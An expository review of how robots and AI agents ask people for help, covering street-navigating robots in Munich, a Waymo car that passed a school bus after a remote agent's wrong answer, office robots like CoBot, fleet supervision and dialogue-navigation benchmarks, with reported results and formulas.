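With no map or satellite navigation, the Autonomous City Explorer (ACE) depended on strangers for its whole route. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich, led by Martin Buss, sent it about 1.5 kilometres from the university to Marienplatz, the city's central square. *Robot Navigates City by Asking for Directions* (2009) reports that the robot arrived after about five hours and interactions with 38 people. It made good progress until it reached a busy pedestrian area, where 21 curious people stopped to look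 at it and talk to it.

ACE used its cameras to find people nearby and asked them to point towards the destination. According to Engadget's *ACE robot asks for directions, purpose in life*, it then asked them to confirm the direction on its screen. This let people correct the robot if it had misread their gesture, but it couldn't reveal that they were mistaken about the route. Someone who wrongly believed that Marienplatz was to the left would point left, see "left" on the screen and confirm it.

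The route offered some protection against that kind of mistake. A robot that takes the wrong street can ask someone else at the next corner, and a second stranger is less likely to share the first one's misunderstanding than the first is to repeat it. Most people in central Munich also know where to find Marienplatz, the city's central square, so their directions were probably much better than they would have been for a dentist's office on a side street.

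The robot's arrival does not show that every direction was right, because it could have recovered from several bad ones along the way. Its travel time does not show how many were bad either, since crowds and conversations also delayed it. To measure accuracy, someone would have to compare each pointing gesture with the true direction from that spot.

A successor called IURO made six trips through the centre of Munich, running for more than 24 hours in total. *The Interactive Urban Robot* (Weiss, 2015) reports that the robot interacted with about 100 pedestrians and that 36 of these interactions included a full conversation about the route. Even if researchers checked all 36 conversations and found wrong directions in four, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 26%, which is too wide a range to choose a value of $C$ for a simulator.

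Strangers may also make different mistakes from owners. *Help, Anyone?* (Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, 2016) points out that it did not matter to the pedestrians whether their help worked. The owner of a household robot wants the mug, so has a reason to get the answer right. But the owner may be answering the tenth question of the day, while a stranger answers one out of curiosity.

### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

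Driverless cars now ask paid staff questions like these. When a car is unsure, it can contact a remote assistance agent, who gives it information or advice while the car keeps driving itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a wrong answer to one of these requests in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

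At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus was on the other side of an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

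The wider investigation began before this incident, in October 2025, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, an evaluation prompted by a media report of a similar case in Atlanta. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. By then, Texas officials had reported at least 19 cases that school year of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). These cases can't all be counted as human mistakes, because a car can also pass a bus without asking anyone. They also can't be used to calculate an error rate for remote staff, which would require knowing how many similar questions staff answered correctly.

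The January 12 exchange is still useful as a case where asking for help made things worse. The car had stopped, as the law required, and asked about the right possibility, but the person rejected it. A perfect helper would have kept the car stopped. KnowNo's guarantee does not cover this kind of human mistake.

The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its account in March 2026. The agent may have had a poor view of the lights, misread the question, or answered too quickly. These causes would need different remedies, such as a better camera image, clearer wording, or a rule that the car must get a second opinion before overriding its own cautious decision. A simulator that flips 5% of answers at random would not distinguish between these causes.

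A second opinion would help only if it came from someone with better information. Four drivers had already passed the bus by the time the agent answered. They had either misread its signals or ignored them, and a car that relied on the surrounding traffic would also have determined that it could go.

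## Helpers who are absent, busy or slow

The remote agent in Austin answered the car, but incorrectly. Sometimes a robot asks for help and gets no answer, and an agent that has always had a helper can then do worse than one that never had help.

*Good Time to Ask* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) tested agents in simulated AI2-THOR kitchens. The agent has to find an object, such as an apple or a dish sponge, and stop within a metre of it with the object in view. At any step it can ask a teacher whether the object is in view. An agent trained with a teacher who was always present succeeded in 70.9% of tasks with familiar kitchens and objects. Without the teacher, the same agent succeeded in 4.8%, compared with 35.2% for an agent that had never had help.

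The teacher's answer is a mask, an image that marks exactly which pixels in the camera view belong to the target. It comes from the simulator's records, so it is always right, and it contains much more information than the agent asked for. An agent trained with plain yes-or-no answers instead succeeded in only 32.8% of familiar tasks, slightly less than the agent that had no help. Template sentences giving the object's colour, rough distance and position in the picture worked about as well as the mask, with a success rate of 74.3%. A person could say such a sentence in a few seconds, but would take much longer to trace the outline of an apple.

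In familiar settings, 35% of the agent's actions were requests for the mask, because each request lowered the score by only 0.01 points, the same as any other step, while success raised it by 10. The agent probably learned to rely on the mask to recognise the target and never learned to recognise it from the camera image alone.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the agent with imperfect masks, shrinking the marked area to as little as 60% of its height or width and shifting its edges by up to five pixels. Success in familiar settings fell from 70.9% to 58.8%. The test imitates a careless outline, but not a teacher who mistakes a potato for an apple or is absent.

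### Training with a part-time teacher

To prepare the agent for a missing teacher, the researchers trained two more versions, one with the teacher present in 25% of training tasks and the other in 75%. The table shows success rates with and without the teacher during the test.

| Teacher in training | Familiar: absent | Familiar: present | New kitchens: absent | New kitchens: present | New kitchens and objects: absent | New kitchens and objects: present |
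|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 35.2% | – | 18.6% | – | 11.9% | – |
| 25% of tasks | 40.6% | 51.6% | 23.1% | 35.7% | 7.9% | 6.6% |
| 75% of tasks | 33.9% | 72.1% | 18.1% | 50.1% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Always | 4.8% | 70.9% | 1.3% | 71.4% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

In familiar settings, the 75% version matches the always-helped agent when the teacher is present and nearly matches the never-helped agent when the teacher is absent. But in new kitchens, its success rate is 21 points lower than help could have made it. When the objects are also new, both part-time versions do worse with a teacher present than the never-helped agent does alone.

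An extra input also told the agent whether the teacher was present, and the teacher never arrived or left during a task. The agent could therefore learn one way of searching with help and another without. A robot in a home usually has to ask and wait to find out that nobody is there, and the person may leave halfway through the task. HANNA also simplifies absence, because any assistant within range always replies.

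### An office robot that had to find its helpers

CoBot, the wheeled robot that asked visitors to click on its map, had no such input. A later version, CoBot-2, carried messages and objects around an office building but had no arms. To change floors, it needed someone to press the lift button, say which lift was coming, hold the door, press the button for the right floor and tell it when they arrived.

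*Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) reports on two weeks of this work. The robot ran for two hours each weekday on four floors and completed 140 tasks in 9 hours and 13 minutes. It spent 1 hour and 2 minutes waiting for help with the lift, and 1 hour and 18 minutes waiting for the people who had requested the tasks to help, for example by loading a parcel. Waiting for help took up about a quarter of its working time, but would not affect its SPL.

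The researchers chose helpers who had some reason to help. People who had requested a task wanted it done, and people at the lift were pressing the buttons anyway. If nobody helped within five minutes, CoBot-2 emailed the research group. If nobody pressed "Done" at the end of a task, it marked the task as complete and moved on, so the 140 tasks may include some that nobody confirmed.

CoBot's early waits for help with the lifts were short partly because the robot was new. In observations reported in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012), someone used the lifts about every five minutes on one floor and every ten on another. Yet CoBot waited an average of only one minute for help during its first 66 trips between floors, because people were following it around or were curious about it. By the next phase the novelty had worn off, and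 the waits were much closer to what the lift traffic would suggest. A trial of only a week or two is likely to make people look more available than they will be a year later.

Rosenthal and Veloso had CoBot fetch someone from an office when nobody came to help. They first surveyed 50 people about when this would be acceptable. Most thought the robot should look for help at the lift first, and 80% said they would be more likely to leave their office if it had already done so. People were less willing to help if they were in a meeting, had helped recently or had helped often. They also disliked wasted trips. If they found someone else already at the lift, 47% said they would help again within eight hours, compared with 69% if nobody was there.

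CoBot waits at the lift for a while, then picks an office by weighing the distance, the chance that the occupant is in and free, and how often it has asked them before. The length of the wait comes from a standard puzzle about whether to rent skis or buy them. If fetching someone takes about three minutes, the robot waits three minutes before it leaves. In the worst case, this takes about twice as long as going to the offices immediately.

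In simulation, going straight to the offices almost always produced a helper in under three minutes, whereas waiting at the lift took five or ten minutes on average, depending on the floor. Waiting first and then fetching someone took a time between the two, and it halved the number of offices disturbed on the busier floor but reduced it by only 20% on the quieter one. In a preliminary trial with the real robot, CoBot waited an average of 190 seconds at the lift before setting off. Rosenthal and Veloso compare this favourably with waits of five to ten minutes, but the 190 seconds excludes the time CoBot then took to find someone and bring them back.

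### Planning around who will answer

A robot can also choose its route with possible helpers in mind. Rosenthal and colleagues studied the occupants of 78 offices in CoBot's building to find out who was available. Several were willing to help, but their work schedules limited when they could, and an available person was not always near the robot.

The researchers built this into a planning method called the human-observation-provider POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a way of planning when a robot is unsure of its own situation, such as where it is. Their version gives each person a location and three numbers. Availability, $\alpha$, is the probability that the person answers at all. Accuracy, $\eta$, is the probability that an answer is correct if one comes. The cost, $\lambda$, is the burden of answering. A request can then end in three ways:

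$$P(\text{correct}) = \alpha\eta, \qquad P(\text{wrong}) = \alpha(1-\eta), \qquad P(\text{no answer}) = 1-\alpha$$

An oracle is the special case where $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are both 1. Noise tests like the one in *Just Ask* change only $\eta$.

Suppose a robot has to choose between two doors and has no idea which is right. The right door earns 10 points, the wrong one loses 10, and a guess averages zero. Answering costs 1 point, and $c$ is the cost of travelling to the helper. The expected score from asking one person is

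$$V = \alpha(20\eta - 10 - \lambda) - c$$

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a robot can ask either of two helpers. One is nearby but available only 30% of the time, and going to them takes 0.5 points off the robot's score. The other is at the far end of the building and answers 90% of the time, but going to them takes off 3 points. Both are right 95% of the time, so an answer from either is worth 8 points on average.

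| Plan | Expected score if an unanswered request is free | If each unanswered request costs 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only the near helper | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Ask only the distant helper | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Try the near helper, then the distant one | 4.8 | 3.3 |

The distant helper is worth more than twice as much as the near one despite the longer trip. If an unanswered request takes no time, the robot should knock on the near door on the way. But if it has to wait there for a while before giving up, it should go straight to the distant helper.

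Rosenthal and colleagues did not penalize the robot for unanswered requests, reasoning that a person who does not answer has not been bothered. They noted that this lets the robot take more risks in choosing whom to ask. The assumption may be reasonable if the person is out of the building, but someone who hears the request and ignores it has still been interrupted. The approach also leaves out the time the robot spends waiting.

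The robot can learn people's availability as it works, just as it learns their accuracy. In simulation, it estimated 67% and 41% for two people who answered 70% and 40% of the time, but this took 1,000 to 2,000 runs. At the rate CoBot-2 completed tasks, 1,000 runs would take about 14 weeks, and a new term might have changed everyone's schedule by then. When nobody answers, a lost robot also slightly lowers its estimate for everyone it might have been asking, including people who are always in.

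The researchers also ran the planner on a model of part of the building with 37 offices. The planner chose a longer route to the laboratory because more of the people along it were likely to be available. The researchers concluded that the detour would make navigation more successful, but they based this on the planned route and did not compare trips by a real robot.

### Busy people and unhelpful people

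A single availability figure does not distinguish people who are busy at the moment from people who would never help. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) separated the two in an online experiment. Each of 140 participants played an IT administrator in a virtual office and went from room to room fixing computers, usually against a time limit. A mail robot sometimes stopped them and asked to be led to a room.

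The robot made 1,260 requests. Participants led it to the right room 29.3% of the time, clicked "Can't Help" 21.3% of the time, and ignored it 45.3% of the time. The other 4.1% of the time they made mistakes, such as leading it to the wrong place. Nanavati and colleagues point out that 37% of the office workers in an earlier study by Rosenthal also noticed a robot that needed help and did nothing.

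They fitted this formula to the results:

$$P(\text{help}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(h - 0.05 - 5.90b - 8.60b\rho)}}$$

Here $b$ is how busy the person is, measured as the least time they need to reach their next job divided by the time they have. The share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked for help is $\rho$, and $h$ is the person's own helpfulness, which is zero for an average participant. The formula gives these probabilities for an average participant:

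| How busy the person is | Robot asked in one of the last five encounters | Robot asked in all five |
|---|---|---|
| On a break ($b$ = 0) | 49% | 49% |
| Just enough time to help and finish ($b$ = 1/7) | 24% | 11% |
| Barely enough time for their own job ($b$ = 1/3) | 7% | Under 1% |

Repeated requests made no significant difference to people on a break but put off people who were busy. Differences between individuals were even larger. When people had just enough time to help and the robot seldom asked, someone one standard deviation above average in helpfulness would help 78% of the time, and someone one standard deviation below average only 3%. One participant felt sorry for the robot because "We've all been the new girl once," while others thought that helping was the job of whoever was responsible for it.

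Nanavati and colleagues used the formula to decide when the robot should ask. The robot starts with an uncertain estimate of how helpful someone is and updates it after each request, so it sometimes asks a stranger partly to improve that estimate. The researchers tested this with another 100 people. Half compared it with a planner that ignored individual differences, and half with one that ignored busyness and repeated requests, which was similar to Rosenthal and colleagues' approach.

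| Average per session | Full model | Ignores individual differences | Ignores busyness and repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7.8 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Times helped | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Times refused or ignored | 3.9 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Correct rooms reached | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Score | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The score is the number of correct rooms minus 0.2 for each request, and the full model scored about 1.5 times as high as the others. It did not lead the robot to significantly more correct rooms. The clearest benefit was that people had to turn the robot down much less often. Several noticed the difference, and one wrote that the robot "stayed away after telling it no."

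Even this robot had privileged information, because the software set each participant's time limit and gave the robot their exact level of busyness. A physical robot would have to guess how busy someone was from clues such as walking speed or a calendar. The participants were also alone in the office, so nobody could leave the robot for a colleague to help. Because wrong directions were so rare, the model counts them the same as not helping.

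A robot that learns who is helpful will send more of its requests to those people. Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could put an unfair burden on women, who tend to be more helpful or are expected to be. They suggest penalising the robot for asking the same person repeatedly, though it would then probably get less help.

### A few supervisors for many robots

So far each robot has had its helpers to itself. Companies that run large fleets usually have a small remote staff who help whichever robots are stuck, so a willing and competent person at their desk can still be unavailable because they are helping another robot.

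*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats this as an allocation problem. $N$ robots share a much smaller number of supervisors, $M$, each of whom can help only one robot at a time. At every step, the program gives each robot a priority score and sends any free supervisor to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping. Supervisors must stay with a robot for a minimum time, which keeps them from switching back and forth between robots. As in ThriftyDAgger, the robots learn from what the supervisors do, but here one correction teaches the whole fleet because all the robots run the same policy.

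The researchers' own scoring rule gives top priority to robots that cannot continue, such as a walking robot that has fallen over, then to robots in unfamiliar situations, and then to robots that are likely to get stuck soon. Early in training, though, the rule leaves fallen robots where they are. The policy is still so poor that they would soon fall again, so the supervisors' time is better used demonstrating the task with fewer robots.

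To compare rules, Hoque and colleagues defined the return on human effort:

$$\mathrm{ROHE} = \frac{M}{N} \cdot \frac{\text{total reward earned by the fleet}}{1 + \text{total time people spent helping}}$$

The algorithm tries to maximise the expected value of this ratio. If a fleet earns the same reward with half as much human time, its score roughly doubles. In simulations with 100 robots, the new rule scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. Two people also remotely supervised four physical robot arms that pushed blocks.

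The measure partly accounts for waiting, since a robot stuck in a queue earns less reward. But it adds up the reward over the whole run, so one terrible hour can have little effect on the total for a good month. The model also treats the robots as independent, so what happens to one has no effect on the others. That is reasonable for arms at separate tables, but much less so for cars on the same streets.

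### When every car asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers had no electricity at one point, and that videos showed driverless Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They passed through more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the power cut, which also caused what Waymo called "a concentrated spike in these requests". The requests piled up, some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

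Waymo did not say how many requests there were, how many people answered them or how long the cars waited. An invented example shows how easily such a queue can form. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 20 remote staff. Each car has a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute, and each answer takes a minute. If the cars' problems are independent, there will be about ten requests a minute, and fewer than one minute in 600 will have more than 20, so the staff would seem to have plenty of time to spare.

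Then the lights go out, and each car's chance of needing an answer rises to 10%. About 100 requests arrive in the first minute, and the staff can answer 20 of them. Many more requests will follow, but even without them the last car in that group would wait about five minutes. Yet if the lights are out for only one hour in every thousand, the average chance of a request rises only from 1% to 1.009%, so a company that planned its staffing around the average would have no warning of the surge.

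This is why a fixed availability figure, like $\alpha$ in Rosenthal and colleagues' model, does not work for shared staff. In the example, someone is free almost all the time on an ordinary day. But cars ask for help when something is wrong, and if the cause is a power cut, hundreds ask at once. The probability that someone is free when a car needs help can therefore be far lower than the overall probability that someone is free. The cars also run similar software, so a situation that makes one unsure will probably make the others unsure too.

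Delays can cause more delays. A driverless car waiting for help at a junction blocks the traffic behind it, which may include other driverless cars that now need help getting around it. But in most simulations, an agent that stops to wait for an answer harms nobody.

People can also be unavailable at the same time. Suppose an office robot can ask any of five colleagues, each of whom is at their desk half the time. If they come and go independently, all five will be away only about 3% of the time. But if they are away because they attend the same meetings, all five will be away half the time, and the robot will be no more likely to find someone than if it had only one colleague to ask.

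Hiring enough staff for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Waymo chose to reduce the number of questions instead. It said it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was smaller, and would now give every car information about power cuts so the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also reported the change.

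Telling the cars about the power cut once can replace hundreds of separate answers, because the cars were unsure for the same reason. But each car still has to determine whether a particular junction is clear. With fewer checks, the cars make more of those decisions alone, and a person has fewer chances to catch a mistake. People do not always catch mistakes, as in the case of the school bus in Austin, but a confirmation check is even less useful if the answer comes after the car has already blocked the street.

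## Ambiguous questions and misunderstood answers

A helper who is well informed, present and quick to reply can still fail a robot if the two misunderstand each other. Most oracles leave little room for misunderstanding. DialFRED's answers come from templates, and Ask-to-Act allows only three kinds of question. But HANNA's agent had to interpret directions written by people, and in new buildings it often failed to follow them. When the helper is a person, the original instruction, the robot's question or the helper's answer can be misunderstood.

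An instruction fails when it fits more than one thing. In *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation*, a person tells the agent "Find the picture" in a home with several pictures. KnowNo's kitchen robot had the same problem when someone told it to use "the drawer" and there were two.

A question fails when the helper cannot tell what it refers to. In one recorded conversation, a person lost in a large virtual house told a remote guide that they were in a fancy living room with a greyish blue fireplace. The guide replied that several rooms had one and asked for more detail.

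An answer fails when the listener applies it to the wrong thing. In another conversation, the guide told the lost person, who was beside a swimming pool, to face it and turn right twice to find two spa rooms. The lost person saw a concierge instead. The guide then realised that there were two pools and told them to start from the larger one. Both conversations come from RAIN, a dataset that *DialNav* (Han, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes.

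### A person who puts the shortest path into words

An earlier collection of conversations, CVDN, made the helper's job easier. For *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, Thomason, Murray and colleagues (2019) recorded 2,050 conversations between pairs of crowdworkers in 83 Matterport3D houses. One worker, the Navigator, received a hint such as "The goal room contains a plant" and had to find the right room. The researchers call this hint ambiguous because two to four rooms have a plant, and underspecified because it gives no route.

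The other worker, called the Oracle, was a person rather than a program. The Oracle saw whatever the Navigator saw and could watch an animation of the next five moves along the shortest path, so they didn't have to locate the Navigator or plan a route. They still had to understand the question, choose landmarks that the Navigator would recognise, and describe the moves in words.

People made mistakes even with the answer on the screen. In 12.5% of a sample of 100 conversations, someone had to correct a misunderstanding or an error. One Oracle apologised and wrote, "I meant for you to look over to the right not the left".

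About 23% of the Navigators' messages were what the researchers call vacuous, such as "Ok, now where?" An Oracle who can see the Navigator's view and the route can answer such a question without more detail. The researchers also report that only 6% of conversations contained vacuous messages, which is hard to believe, since about 78 messages would have to fit into six conversations.

The sample also shows how much a message can depend on its context.

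| What the listener needs to know | Share of conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The Navigator's position and heading | 92.5% | "Turn slightly to your right" |
| Where the Navigator has already been | 14.0% | "You were there briefly but left" |
| The question just asked | 13.0% | "ya" |
| Earlier messages | 3.5% | "Are these the yellow lights you were talking about?" |

Recorded answers are a poor substitute for a live helper because they assume the agent followed the human's route. Thomason and colleagues divided recorded conversations into 7,415 exercises. Each one places an agent where the human Navigator stood, gives it the conversation so far, and measures how much closer it gets to the goal. Suppose the last answer was to turn right and go down the hallway, but the agent turns left into a kitchen. The next recorded answer, "turn slightly to your right", was given from where the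 human went, so it means something else in the kitchen. The agent cannot ask its own question, and nobody is there to give new directions.

The exercises therefore test how well an agent understands a conversation between two people. In unseen buildings, the best of the original agents got 2.35 metres closer to the goal, while the human Navigators got about 8.5 metres closer. The conversation helped the agent, which got only 1.90 metres closer when it was given only the name of the target object.

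Even these conversations probably show people at their most helpful, because the workers rated each other after every task and the researchers barred anyone whose average fell below 4 out of 5.

### A guide who has to find the robot first

Han and colleagues object to helpers who always know where the agent is. They argue that if the helper knows everything, even a bare "help" can get a perfect answer, so the agent has no reason to ask a good question and the helper has no reason to read it carefully.

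In the DialNav task, the guide knows the building but not the Navigator's position. To collect RAIN, the researchers paired up volunteers and gave the guide a list of the rooms and their contents, plus a view of the house to explore freely. After reading a question, the guide picked the spot where they thought the Navigator was, and the software showed the shortest path from there. If the guess was wrong, the guide would give directions that suited the guessed spot rather than the Navigator's actual position.

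People asked much fuller questions under these conditions. The average question in RAIN has 28 words and the average answer has 42, compared with about 11 and 16 in CVDN. The pairs also needed fewer exchanges, about two per task instead of three. In a sample of 100 conversations, 97% of the opening questions described the Navigator's surroundings. Even so, the guides asked for clarification in 15% of their first replies.

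Han and colleagues then replaced both people with trained programs. One program wrote the agent's questions, another used them to estimate the agent's position, a third wrote the guide's directions, and a fourth chose the agent's moves. The table shows how often the agent stopped in the right room.

| Setup | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings (test set) |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 18.2% | 12.7% |
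| Conversation with a guide who must locate the agent | 27.0% | 11.9% |
| Conversation with a guide who is told the agent's position | 31.4% | 17.3% |

In unseen buildings, the conversation did not help unless the guide knew the agent's position. The guide's estimates of that position were off by an average of 22.9 metres. With questions written by people, the same program was off by an average of 15.3 metres and came within three metres 23% of the time. Random guesses were off by an average of 21.5 metres. The comparison is rough, because the agent and the human Navigators asked from different places, but the agent's questions seem to have given the guide almost no information about its position.

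But locating the agent was only part of the problem. Giving the guide the agent's exact position raised the score by about five points in the test buildings, and the agent still failed more than four-fifths of its tasks. The guide was also much simpler than a person. One program estimated the agent's position using only its latest question, and another wrote directions from the route alone. Neither could ask the agent to clarify an ambiguous question, such as which fireplace it meant.

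Human pairs did far better. The researchers ran 2,421 conversations and removed those that had technical faults or took more than 22 minutes. All 2,231 conversations left in RAIN end in the goal room, so the human success rate was at least 92% even if every removed attempt was a failure. People could press a button to check whether they had arrived and carry on if they were wrong, whereas the agent's first stop was final. But this advantage explains little of the gap. With the conversation switched on, the agent passed through the goal room in only 19% of the test tasks, so unlimited guesses along the same routes could not have raised its success rate above that.

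Newer language models can probably describe a room much better than these programs did. The nearly perfect results that Sheng and colleagues reported in 2026 do not prove this, though, because the simulator gave their guide the agent's position.

### Choosing the request a person will understand

A robot can improve its questions by predicting how a person will interpret them. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (2014), Tellex, Knepper and colleagues gave this ability to a team of small robots that assembled IKEA tables. The robots ran into a problem about every two minutes, for example when a table leg slipped out of a gripper. The software worked out how a person could fix the problem, then searched for the best sentence to request that help.

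It gave each possible sentence $\Lambda$ this score:

$$h(\Lambda) = \frac{\sum_{\Gamma:\,\gamma_a = \gamma_a^{*}} p(\Phi \mid \Gamma, \Lambda, M)}{\sum_{\Gamma'} p(\Phi \mid \Gamma', \Lambda, M)}$$

Here $M$ is the robot's model of the scene, $\Gamma$ is one way of matching the words to objects and actions, and $p(\Phi \mid \Gamma, \Lambda, M)$ measures how well the words fit that match. The action in an interpretation is $\gamma_a$, and the action the robot is requesting is $\gamma_a^{*}$. The numerator adds up this measure over the interpretations where $\gamma_a = \gamma_a^{*}$, and the denominator adds it up over all interpretations. The score is therefore the probability that the person will understand the request correctly.

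Suppose there are two white legs, and the robot needs the one on the black table. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Request | Fit with the right leg | Fit with the other leg | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me the white leg" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 |

A simpler version of the method scored sentences only by how well they fitted the right action. It would choose the short request, because adding a phrase can never improve the fit. The full version chooses a request that fits slightly worse but rules out the other leg.

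Tellex and colleagues first tested the requests online. Participants saw a picture of the scene, read a request, and chose which of five videos showed the action the robot needed.

| Request | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21.0% |
| Template, such as "Please hand me part 2" | 47.0% |
| Best fit with the right action | 52.3% |
| Most likely to be understood | 64.3% |
| Written by the researchers | 94.0% |

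The request "Help me" worked no better than guessing, although Han and colleagues say an all-knowing guide can answer it perfectly. The full method did much better but still scored 30 points lower than the researchers' own sentences. Many people confused the leg "near" the black table with the one "under" it, and the robot's small vocabulary did not include "next to".

In a second test, 16 people worked on their own assembly task while the robots built a table nearby and sometimes asked for help. Half the people heard only "Please help me", and the other half heard the specific requests.

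| Measure | "Please help me" | Specific request | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help given without an error | 57.1% | 77.6% | 0.039 |
| Problem fixed within 60 seconds | 70.3% | 80% | 0.174 |
| Time taken, except when handing over parts | 33.3 s | 25.1 s | 0.092 |

Only the drop in errors was statistically significant. The researchers think the success rates were closer because people had a minute to try different things until one worked. Vague requests may therefore require more effort from people than a success rate indicates. Participants also rated the robots that made specific requests as much better at communicating what they needed.

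Even in this physical laboratory, the robots had some privileged information from a motion-capture system that tracked every part, robot and person, so they did not have to recognise a table leg by camera. The researchers also displayed the requests on a large screen in case people misheard the synthetic voice. Some participants still asked the robots what they meant, and the robots could not answer.

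### Judging an answer by where it leads

*R2H* (Fan, Gu and colleagues, 2023) judged helper programs by how much closer the navigator got to the goal with their directions, rather than by the simplest test, which is to compare their wording with a person's. The programs received pictures of the next part of the shortest path and had to turn them into directions.

In one test, researchers replaced the human helper's latest answer in CVDN conversations with a program's and had the same navigation agent follow each version. In unseen buildings, the agent advanced 5.1 metres with the human answers and 4.9 metres with those from SeeRee, a model the researchers had trained. It advanced 3.6 metres with mPLUG-Owl, a general-purpose model that reads images and text, and 2.8 metres with an older helper called RMM.

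They also compared three versions of SeeRee. The table gives each version's BLEU-2 score, which measures how closely its wording matched the human answers, based on shared words and pairs of words.

| Version of SeeRee | Similarity to human wording | Agent's progress, unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10.0 | 4.7 m |
| Better at processing long series of pictures | 13.9 | 4.7 m |
| Also trained on human answers rewritten as numbered steps | 13.2 | 4.9 m |

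Fan and colleagues conclude from the last version that sounding more like a person does not necessarily make a helper more useful. The gain was only 0.2 metres in unseen buildings, though it was 0.6 metres in seen ones. The second version supports this conclusion at least as well, because its wording became much closer to human wording while the agent's progress in unseen buildings stayed the same.

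DialNav offers similar evidence. When Han and colleagues had a general language model write the guide's answers, the answers' fluency score rose from 6.8 to 9.0 out of 10, but the agent's success rate in seen buildings fell from 27.0% to 22.2%.

Fan and colleagues then had people do the navigating on 60 routes. The participants could ask the helper program questions at any time, and they rated its answers.

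| Helper | Progress towards the goal | Naturalness (out of 100) | Faithfulness (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.54 m | – | – |
| RMM | 6.32 m | 73 | 59 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 8.44 m | 75 | 60 |
| SeeRee | 9.89 m | 72 | 75 |

People made the most progress with the helper they rated least natural, although the naturalness scores were almost equal. The helpers differed much more in faithfulness.

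Which helper did best also depended on the navigator. With people, it was SeeRee. In a similar test with a program as the navigator, mPLUG-Owl led to the most progress by the end of the conversation, although its results varied more than SeeRee's. The rankings may have differed partly because the program asked a question after every four moves, whether or not it needed to, while people asked when they wanted to.

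In these trials the person is lost and the program helps, which reverses the usual roles. The trials show that people can use a program's directions, but they don't show that a robot could use directions from a person. People are also good at making sense of a clumsy answer, so the same directions might be less useful to a robot.

### Real users give shorter answers

In Collaborative Instance Object Navigation (CoIN), the task behind CoIN-Bench, users name only the target's category because the researchers thought people would not want to describe an object in detail before the search began. Each home contains about five other objects of the same kind as the target. Zorzi and colleagues later made the amount of detail adjustable, with six levels from "bed" to "blue patchwork bed near a wooden nightstand".

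The original CoIN agent, AIUTA, tries to answer its own questions before it bothers the user. When it sees a picture on a wall, for example, it writes a description and then checks each detail by asking a vision-language model questions such as "Is the frame black?" The model must choose between "yes", "no" and "I don't know". The agent measures the model's uncertainty as

$$u = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i}{\log 3}$$

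where $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the probabilities of the three answers. It discards the detail if $u$ is above 0.75. If the probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, $u$ is about 0.56 and the detail stays. If they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, $u$ is about 0.86 and the agent drops it.

A language model then rates from 0 to 10 how well the description matches what the user has said so far. The agent stops at the object if the rating is 7 or more, moves on if it is below 5, and otherwise asks the user one question about the target. In one test, the agent with self-checking and the option to move on without asking succeeded in 14.5% of tasks and asked 1.7 questions per successful task. Without either, it succeeded in 9.2% of tasks and asked 3.6 questions per successful task.

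To compare real and simulated users, the researchers chose 40 tasks partly because the targets were easy to detect, which made these tasks much easier than the full benchmark. The agent succeeded in 17 of the 40 tasks with each kind of user. It asked real users slightly more questions, 1.29 per successful task compared with 1.10 for simulated users. Forty tasks are too few to rule out a large difference in success. The 20 participants all had backgrounds in engineering, computer science or related fields, so they may have been better than most people at guessing what the agent needed to know.

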